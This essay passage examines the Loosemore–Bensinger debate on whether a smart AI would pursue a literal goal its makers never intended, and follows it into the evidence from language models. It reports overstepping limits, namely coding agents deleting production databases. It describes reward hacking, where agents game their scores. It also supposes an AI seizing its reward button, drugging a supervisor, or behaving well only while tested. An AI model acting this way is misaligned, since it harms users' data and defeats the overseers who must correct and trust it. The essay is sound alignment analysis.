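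Someone else proposed that Loosemore simply meant rigid goals. He replied that rigidity was not the issue and gave an example. A superintelligent gardener has the goal of picking some strawberries, and its planning mechanism concludes that it must use a flamethrower. It predicts that the strawberries will reach the kitchen as smears of charcoal, and it hears the people there protest. It knows that its programming is bad, but the programming makes it go ahead anyway. Loosemore said that an AI in that position acts as though it believes its planning engine is always right.

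The gardener is a poor model of the drip machine because producing charcoal fails the gardener's own goal, whereas the drip achieves the goal the machine's programmers wrote. Any competent planner with the gardener's goal would give the flamethrower a low score and choose a basket. Giving the drip machine a better planner would only make it carry out the drip more efficiently.

Another commenter noticed that Loosemore seemed to have two doctrines, one in which the AI does something dumb because it thinks it is correct, and one in which it sees that the action is dumb but has to do it anyway. Loosemore saw no substantial difference, but said he had meant something very close to the second. Asked whether MIRI's writers think the danger comes from AIs that believe themselves infallible, he answered, "MIRI do not think that." With that answer he conceded most of what Furcas had said. The answer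 also removes the contradiction, because knowing that one can be wrong is a belief, while going ahead anyway is a rule for action. A referee can know that he makes mistakes and still follow a rule that his decisions are final.

Loosemore then relied more heavily on his claim about development. He agreed that certain planning mechanisms "absolutely would" produce the behavior in the stories, but he wasn't worried because he thought an AI that used them would never learn enough to outsmart humanity. This is a prediction about engineering. It is reasonable for a machine that makes mistakes like the gardener's, but much weaker for one whose only fault is its goal because, as Bensinger had told Kruel, a bad goal doesn't cause the practical failures that bad plans do.

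Several readers accused Loosemore of the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, in which someone protects a general claim from counterexamples by redefining its terms. They thought he had defined superintelligence as whatever is smart enough not to make this mistake. Loosemore replied with the case of a person who says that a sea slug bit off a swimmer's leg. Answering that sea slugs can't do that is not a fallacy, because a soft mouth can't bite through bone. He thought that anyone who worked out the details of the drip machine would find it just as incapable of superintelligence. The reply clears him of the fallacy, but he then has to show that the machine's incapacity is as plain as the slug's, and the contradiction he offered doesn't show that.

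Soares (2015), writing for MIRI in *The Value Learning Problem*, observed that people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not conclude that contraception is abhorrent. They understand the process that made them but feel no need to change their preferences to match. He argued that an AI could likewise understand what its makers intended, but would act on it only if they had built it to do so.

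When MIRI announced *The Value Learning Problem* on LessWrong, readers objected that many people do think contraception is wrong because of what sex is for. But most of those people believe that God gave sex its purpose, so they already care about following it. The AI in the drip story has no such commitment to its makers. The comparison is also imperfect because natural selection has no real intentions and never protests. It is still awkward for Loosemore, because people are his main example of minds that run on weak constraints.

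### A worked example

A small calculation with invented numbers shows the difference between doubting one's reasoning and changing one's goal. Suppose an AI's utility function counts units of dopamine, and that a drip would score 100 while better lives would score 60. The AI knows that it makes mistakes, so it allows a 10% chance that the drip plan will yield nothing:

drip: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90

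better lives: 60

The AI chooses the drip. It would choose better lives only if it thought the drip had more than a 40% chance of failing. It may be certain that its programmers object, but their objection doesn't affect its calculation unless they can interfere with the plan.

Now suppose the utility function gives 1 to an outcome that the programmers would approve and 0 to any other. The AI estimates a 1% chance that they would approve of the drip and a 99% chance that they would approve of better lives:

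drip: 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01

better lives: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

Better lives win easily, and the programmers' protests are now evidence about the very thing the AI is trying to achieve.

The example counts against Loosemore's claim of a contradiction. The AI with the dopamine goal admits that it is fallible, takes this properly into account and still chooses the drip. More humility of the same kind would only change its estimate of whether the drip will work. The protests would count against the goal itself only if somebody gave the AI a way to treat that goal as possibly mistaken. The commenter who had asked about "forcing people" knew of no standard that an AI could use to revise its highest goal.

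But the example assumes an AI that multiplies scores by probabilities and picks the option with the highest total, so it does not refute Loosemore's claim that a mind need not be built around such a formula. One participant who thought Loosemore had misread MIRI agreed with him about this. That participant thought Bensinger had shown that "a fairly specific architecture" would ignore its makers' wishes, but not that most AIs would.

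The commenter who had coined "goal infallibility" argued that the escape is illusory, because whatever process an AI uses to change its goals is its real, fixed goal. The other participant replied that this makes the word "goal" meaningless. A paperclip-making program that crashes is also running its code, but nobody says that crashing was its goal.

The commenter who had asked about "forcing people" also sketched how a network of weak constraints might choose what to do. The designers would include the AI's own action as one element of the network and add a constraint that favors good outcomes. With some adjustment to prevent wishful thinking, the result would differ little from a machine that maximizes expected utility. Loosemore said that he had published some details of his own design but was keeping most of it private, because the mechanisms that made it safer would also make it extremely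 powerful.

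## The points on which they part, and what language models have shown

In 2013 no machine could talk sensibly with a person about what that person meant. Language models, which are neural networks that learn by predicting text, now do so routinely, so people can check parts of the dispute against working systems. Three questions divide Bensinger from Loosemore:

- Will machines understand people's intentions before they are too powerful to correct?
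- Does an AI that understands an intention tend to act on it?
- Are an AI's goals a separate formula, or does it learn them along with everything else?

### Understanding before power

In 2010 a LessWrong commenter wrote that controlling the Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky answered, "Well said." On that view, there would be only a short gap between the first machine that could follow an ordinary request and the first one people could not stop. Matthew Barnett, who has worked on AI forecasting, quotes the exchange in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). By then OpenAI had released GPT-4, a language model that followed ordinary requests well but could not take control of anything. Barnett also quotes Bensinger's admission that he and Yudkowsky had not expected this level of language ability before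 AI could match people at science in general. The 2010 prediction may still come true, because the commenter meant only that the gap would be shorter than a few decades. But even a gap of a few years would be much longer than Bensinger's post allowed for.

Barnett wrote mainly about value identification, the problem of producing a usable function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. He agreed that MIRI's writers never thought a superintelligence would fail to understand human values. But an AI that understands them might lie or stay silent, so its understanding alone doesn't give people a usable function. He argued that GPT-4 came close to providing one, because anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good, and he judged its answers nearly as reliable as an average person's. He expected a later model to serve as an adequate "human value function".

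Barnett claimed that MIRI had expected two hard problems, specifying the function and getting an AI to maximize it, and that the first had turned out to be easier than MIRI said. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values. As evidence of what MIRI had expected, he cited a 2017 talk in which Soares used a scene from the Disney film *Fantasia*, where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. Barnett did not expect AIs of the near future to fail so badly at such a task.

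Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger all replied. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was getting something into an AI's preferences, and had stressed the complexity of human wishes because it makes that part harder. He wrote that better prediction helps only in the way smoother ball bearings would help someone build a perpetual motion machine. Barnett answered that he had explicitly said MIRI never expected AIs to misunderstand people, and that Yudkowsky was arguing against a claim Barnett had not made.

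Bensinger asked what people gain by asking an AI about values when they could already ask a human. Another participant compared Barnett's idea to a program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers what is good. This comparison understates the change because, as someone pointed out in reply, a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas designers can build a language model into the system that makes the decision.

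Soares had a better objection. He agreed that a model can work out what to do when a woman is in labor and the car has a flat tire, but he thought the hard part is "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for", meaning concepts that still pick out good outcomes when a very powerful machine searches for whatever fits them best. He didn't think ordinary people could do this directly either, though careful people might do it indirectly, for example by pointing the machine at what humanity would want on reflection. When Barnett asked for a testable prediction, Soares proposed training a model only on text from 1990 or earlier and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He expected that the next models would not come up with such an indirect answer, though he admitted the test was only loosely related to his point.

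Yudkowsky's smiley-face network illustrates Soares's objection. A judge can be right about every outcome people are likely to ask about and still give its top score to something bizarre, which a powerful search would find. Barnett's evidence came from ordinary questions, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4's judgments would stay accurate under such a search. But the evidence does count against several of Bensinger's 2013 objections to Do What I Mean, which were guesses that human meaning would be extremely hard for a machine to learn.

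### Bostrom's sentence

One reader of Barnett's essay described the change as a matter of timing. He wrote that in 2007, people who thought about the problem knew a superintelligence could work out human values, but this didn't help because the superintelligence would kill them. By 2023, a language model could supply an approximate version of those values while people were still in charge.

The same point about timing lay behind a confusing dispute in 2025 over a passage in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom describes an AI that pursues its goal of making people happy by putting electrodes in the pleasure centers of their brains. He writes that the AI "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant", but that its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant. A LessWrong writer known as JDP quoted this passage as a mistake, because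 AIs would probably understand people's goals before becoming superintelligent. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, was baffled, since Bostrom's AI plainly does understand.

JDP said he meant the moment when programmers write the goal. Bostrom points out that programming languages contain no term for happiness, so a programmer would have to define it using mathematical operations and memory addresses. In Bostrom's scenario, no machine can help because none has the concept yet. By the time the AI acquires it, its goal is fixed and nobody can correct it. JDP argued that neural networks have changed this order, because they represent happiness well while people can still alter them. Designers could therefore use that representation to specify the goal. After a long exchange, Habryka said he could at least see roughly how the argument went.

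Habryka was right about the sentence, and JDP has a good point about the order of events. But even if a network contains a concept, designers may not know how to extract it exactly or train an AI to pursue it. One commenter argued that early understanding would contradict Bostrom only if training an AI at that stage also made it care about the right things. JDP did not claim that this would happen by default. He expected bad results from simply rewarding an AI whenever a language model approved of its behavior, but he thought a problem that once had no solution even in principle had become "merely tricky".

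Seth Herd, who writes about how to give AIs safe goals, drew a practical conclusion from the new timing in *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* (2023). The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had recently used Loosemore's phrase in a public debate, when discussing the example of an AI that fixes climate change by eliminating humans. She called it a fallacy to think that a machine smarter than people in every way would not understand why they had asked it to fix climate change. Herd answered, as Bensinger had, that understanding a request doesn't make an AI want to fulfill it.

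But Herd thinks earlier writers went too far in treating the AI's knowledge as irrelevant. They assumed an AI might improve at an unpredictable pace, so people would have to set its goals before it learned anything. Neural networks have learned at a fairly predictable pace, so developers could pause training once an AI understands human values reasonably well but is not yet superhuman, and set its goals then. Herd expects the predictable pace to end when an AI starts to direct its own learning, so developers would have to pause before that. He also credits Loosemore with the similar view that Do What I Mean is not automatic, but people could plausibly build an AI that infers their intentions and checks with them when it is likely to violate those intentions.

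### From understanding to acting

Barnett took the title of Bensinger's post to mean an AI that follows its utility function too exactly, though it could also suggest one that disobeys its instructions. Bensinger agreed with Barnett's reading but said some of the post's points now seemed false to him, especially the assumption that people could give an AI a utility function they had written themselves. He had written the post soon after first learning about the subject, before he worked at MIRI. Another reader complained that a post about hand-coded utility functions doesn't apply to language models at all, and that "doesn't" in the title should have been "might not". This is fair for language models, since people have to find out by observation whether a model acts on what it understands.

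Language models usually carry out everyday requests the way the user meant them. When Barnett looked back at his essay a year later, he put more weight on this behavior and less on what MIRI had said. He wrote that around 2015, people who worried about AI expected a general AI to follow its goal rigidly to an extreme that nobody intended. How models handle requests is better evidence against the literal genie than GPT-4's answers to moral questions, because it concerns behavior. Barnett gave no error rate, but users would quickly notice if models regularly took requests literally.

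The failures are harder to interpret. Some users of Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, have reported that it deleted their production database, the live data that a business runs on. A LessWrong commenter argued that ignorance cannot explain this. The commenter said that when asked whether an ordinary database command will delete data, Claude answers correctly about 100% of the time, and that it says about as reliably that running the command is a bad idea. The commenter didn't think Claude wanted to delete the data either.

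Those percentages are one person's estimates, not experimental results. The questions also draw Claude's attention to a danger it might not consider in the middle of a long task. If the description is roughly right, though, the agent did something it would have advised against, like Loosemore's gardener, which knows that a flamethrower will ruin the strawberries and uses it anyway. Loosemore thought that a machine with this flaw could never become very capable. But a coding agent that is useful on most days and occasionally wipes a database suggests that a machine can have a milder form of the flaw and still be quite capable.

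Reward hacking is closer to what Bensinger described. It means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the task that the measure stands for. It arises especially in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by strengthening whatever behavior earned a high score. JDP ran into it in his own project, where he struggled to get an agent to do what he meant. When he blocked one way of gaming the score, the agent would move to the nearest one still open.

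Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* mentions "various signs" that existing models have motives of this sort, such as wanting whatever training rewards. It proposes giving such an AI what it wants while little is needed to satisfy it, for instance by assigning the high score it is after. Redwood Research does not expect this to work indefinitely as AIs become more capable. An AI that really wanted the score would be much like Bensinger's machine, because its utility function would be the score and would leave out what the developers intended. But cheating alone doesn't prove that an AI wants the score, because training might have strengthened the habit without giving the AI any such goal.

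The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, gives some weight to the apparent niceness of today's models but doubts that it will last. He attributes it to imitative learning, in which a model learns to predict what people write and then produces similar text. He calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior", and thinks it makes helpfulness and honesty easy to bring out. Byrnes expects later AIs to get their abilities from reinforcement learning instead, and predicts that they will treat people as a resource to manipulate.

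A commenter replied that Byrnes pictures the reward as a few lines of code, which leads to worries about literal genies, whereas developers also use ratings from people or other AIs. A person's rating is harder to satisfy by being literal, but what people approve of can still differ from what they value. Soares recalled an old example of Yudkowsky's in which an AI is unsure whether it is supposed to pursue what people value or what they approve of. It could find out by building something that looks good to people but isn't, and seeing whether they rate it highly.

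### Goals inside a trained network

Developers of a language model choose the network's general structure and a measure of success, and a training procedure then adjusts billions of numbers inside the network until it scores well. Nobody writes a utility function into it. The result doesn't match either of Loosemore's classes. Unlike a Canonical Logical AI, it has no list of explicit statements and no separate part that stores goals. Like a swarm relaxation intelligence, it consists of many small elements that mean little on their own, but it runs through a fixed series of calculations instead of letting those elements settle together into an answer. The calculations produce a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the network then repeats the process.

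A language model also develops in a different order from Bensinger's seed AI, which has its goal from the start and learns about people later. One participant in the dispute over Bostrom's sentence observed that developers now train a model's knowledge first and add the behavior much later, as "a thin patch". The measure used for training is still a formula, but it is an open question whether the network ends up pursuing that measure, something else or nothing in particular.

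JDP cites evidence that networks trained on different tasks come to represent the world in similar ways, which supports Loosemore's hope that such systems would share people's concepts. His stronger claim, that they can't produce nasty surprises, has less support. Adding a little carefully chosen noise to a picture of an apple can make an image-recognition network label it a dog. Newer training methods reduce this problem, and the noise that still fools a network trained to read handwritten digits tends to make a digit really look like a different one. JDP acknowledges that these methods have not fully solved the problem.

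Similar knowledge also doesn't guarantee similar goals. JDP still thinks a machine could understand the world as people do and be devoted to a pointless goal. Another commenter quoted someone who posts as roon on OpenAI's difficulty in reproducing a model's personality. Roon wrote that repeating the reinforcement learning with the same data but a different random starting point gives a slightly different personality.

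Herd describes ways to connect an AI's goals to concepts it has already learned. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a limited set of answers, and the model extends their preferences to new cases remarkably well because it already has the relevant concepts. Designers could also state an agent's main goals in English. In a plan Herd takes from Byrnes, designers would get a partly trained AI to think about "human flourishing", see which parts of the network become active, and make the system that assigns value favor those parts. Herd expects such methods to produce only a loose match with human values at first and leaves open whether the match would survive further learning.

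Yudkowsky rejected a similar idea when he and Barnett argued again in 2024. Barnett had said that a function for judging outcomes would simplify the problem, since designers could connect it to an AI directly. Yudkowsky answered that any such function has to exist physically, perhaps as a person pressing a button. He argued that an AI that investigates what controls the button will discover that it can drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. Barnett was more optimistic about keeping the supervisor in control, partly because judging work tends to be easier than producing it.

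A commenter on Barnett's essay explained why better understanding might not help. Suppose that training tends to find the simplest goal that fits the data, so that each extra bit needed to describe a goal makes it half as likely:

probability of a goal ∝ 2^(−length of its description in bits)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that describing the goal people want takes 1,010 bits from scratch, while a bad goal that fits the training data equally well takes 1,000. The bad goal is then 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely. If the AI already has a good model of the world that contains both concepts, the right goal takes only 20 bits to specify and the bad one 10, but the bad one is still 1,024 times as likely. Understanding the world better helps only if it shortens the description of the right goal by more than it shortens the others.

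The argument assumes that training selects goals by simplicity and that a language model has goals of this kind. Another commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and does not have them. Someone replied that a model by itself only produces probabilities, and that any real agency would come from the software that runs it repeatedly and acts on the results. They didn't settle the question, so it is risky to infer either good or bad goals from a model's behavior.

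*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) says its author has become less pessimistic over the past five years, mainly because of how language models turned out. It argues that certain older worries don't apply to these models. The author still guesses that only 10% to 20% of the work is done and does not expect people to finish it before superintelligence arrives.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks the central difficulty is that an AI has to behave safely in new, high-stakes situations where developers cannot test it directly or learn from a mistake. This limits what we can conclude from models that people can still correct. An AI that behaves well only while it needs people's approval, like the one with the reward button, could pass every test they give it.

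But developers may not need an AI that shares all human values. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI with alien motives can still follow instructions safely "on the inputs that matter". He also suggests that training on large amounts of human writing may make AIs less alien than pessimists assume. On this view, a long record of doing what users meant is relevant evidence, and it becomes stronger as developers give models harder and less familiar tasks. The record can't include a case where a model was free to ignore everyone, because developers could not safely run that test.
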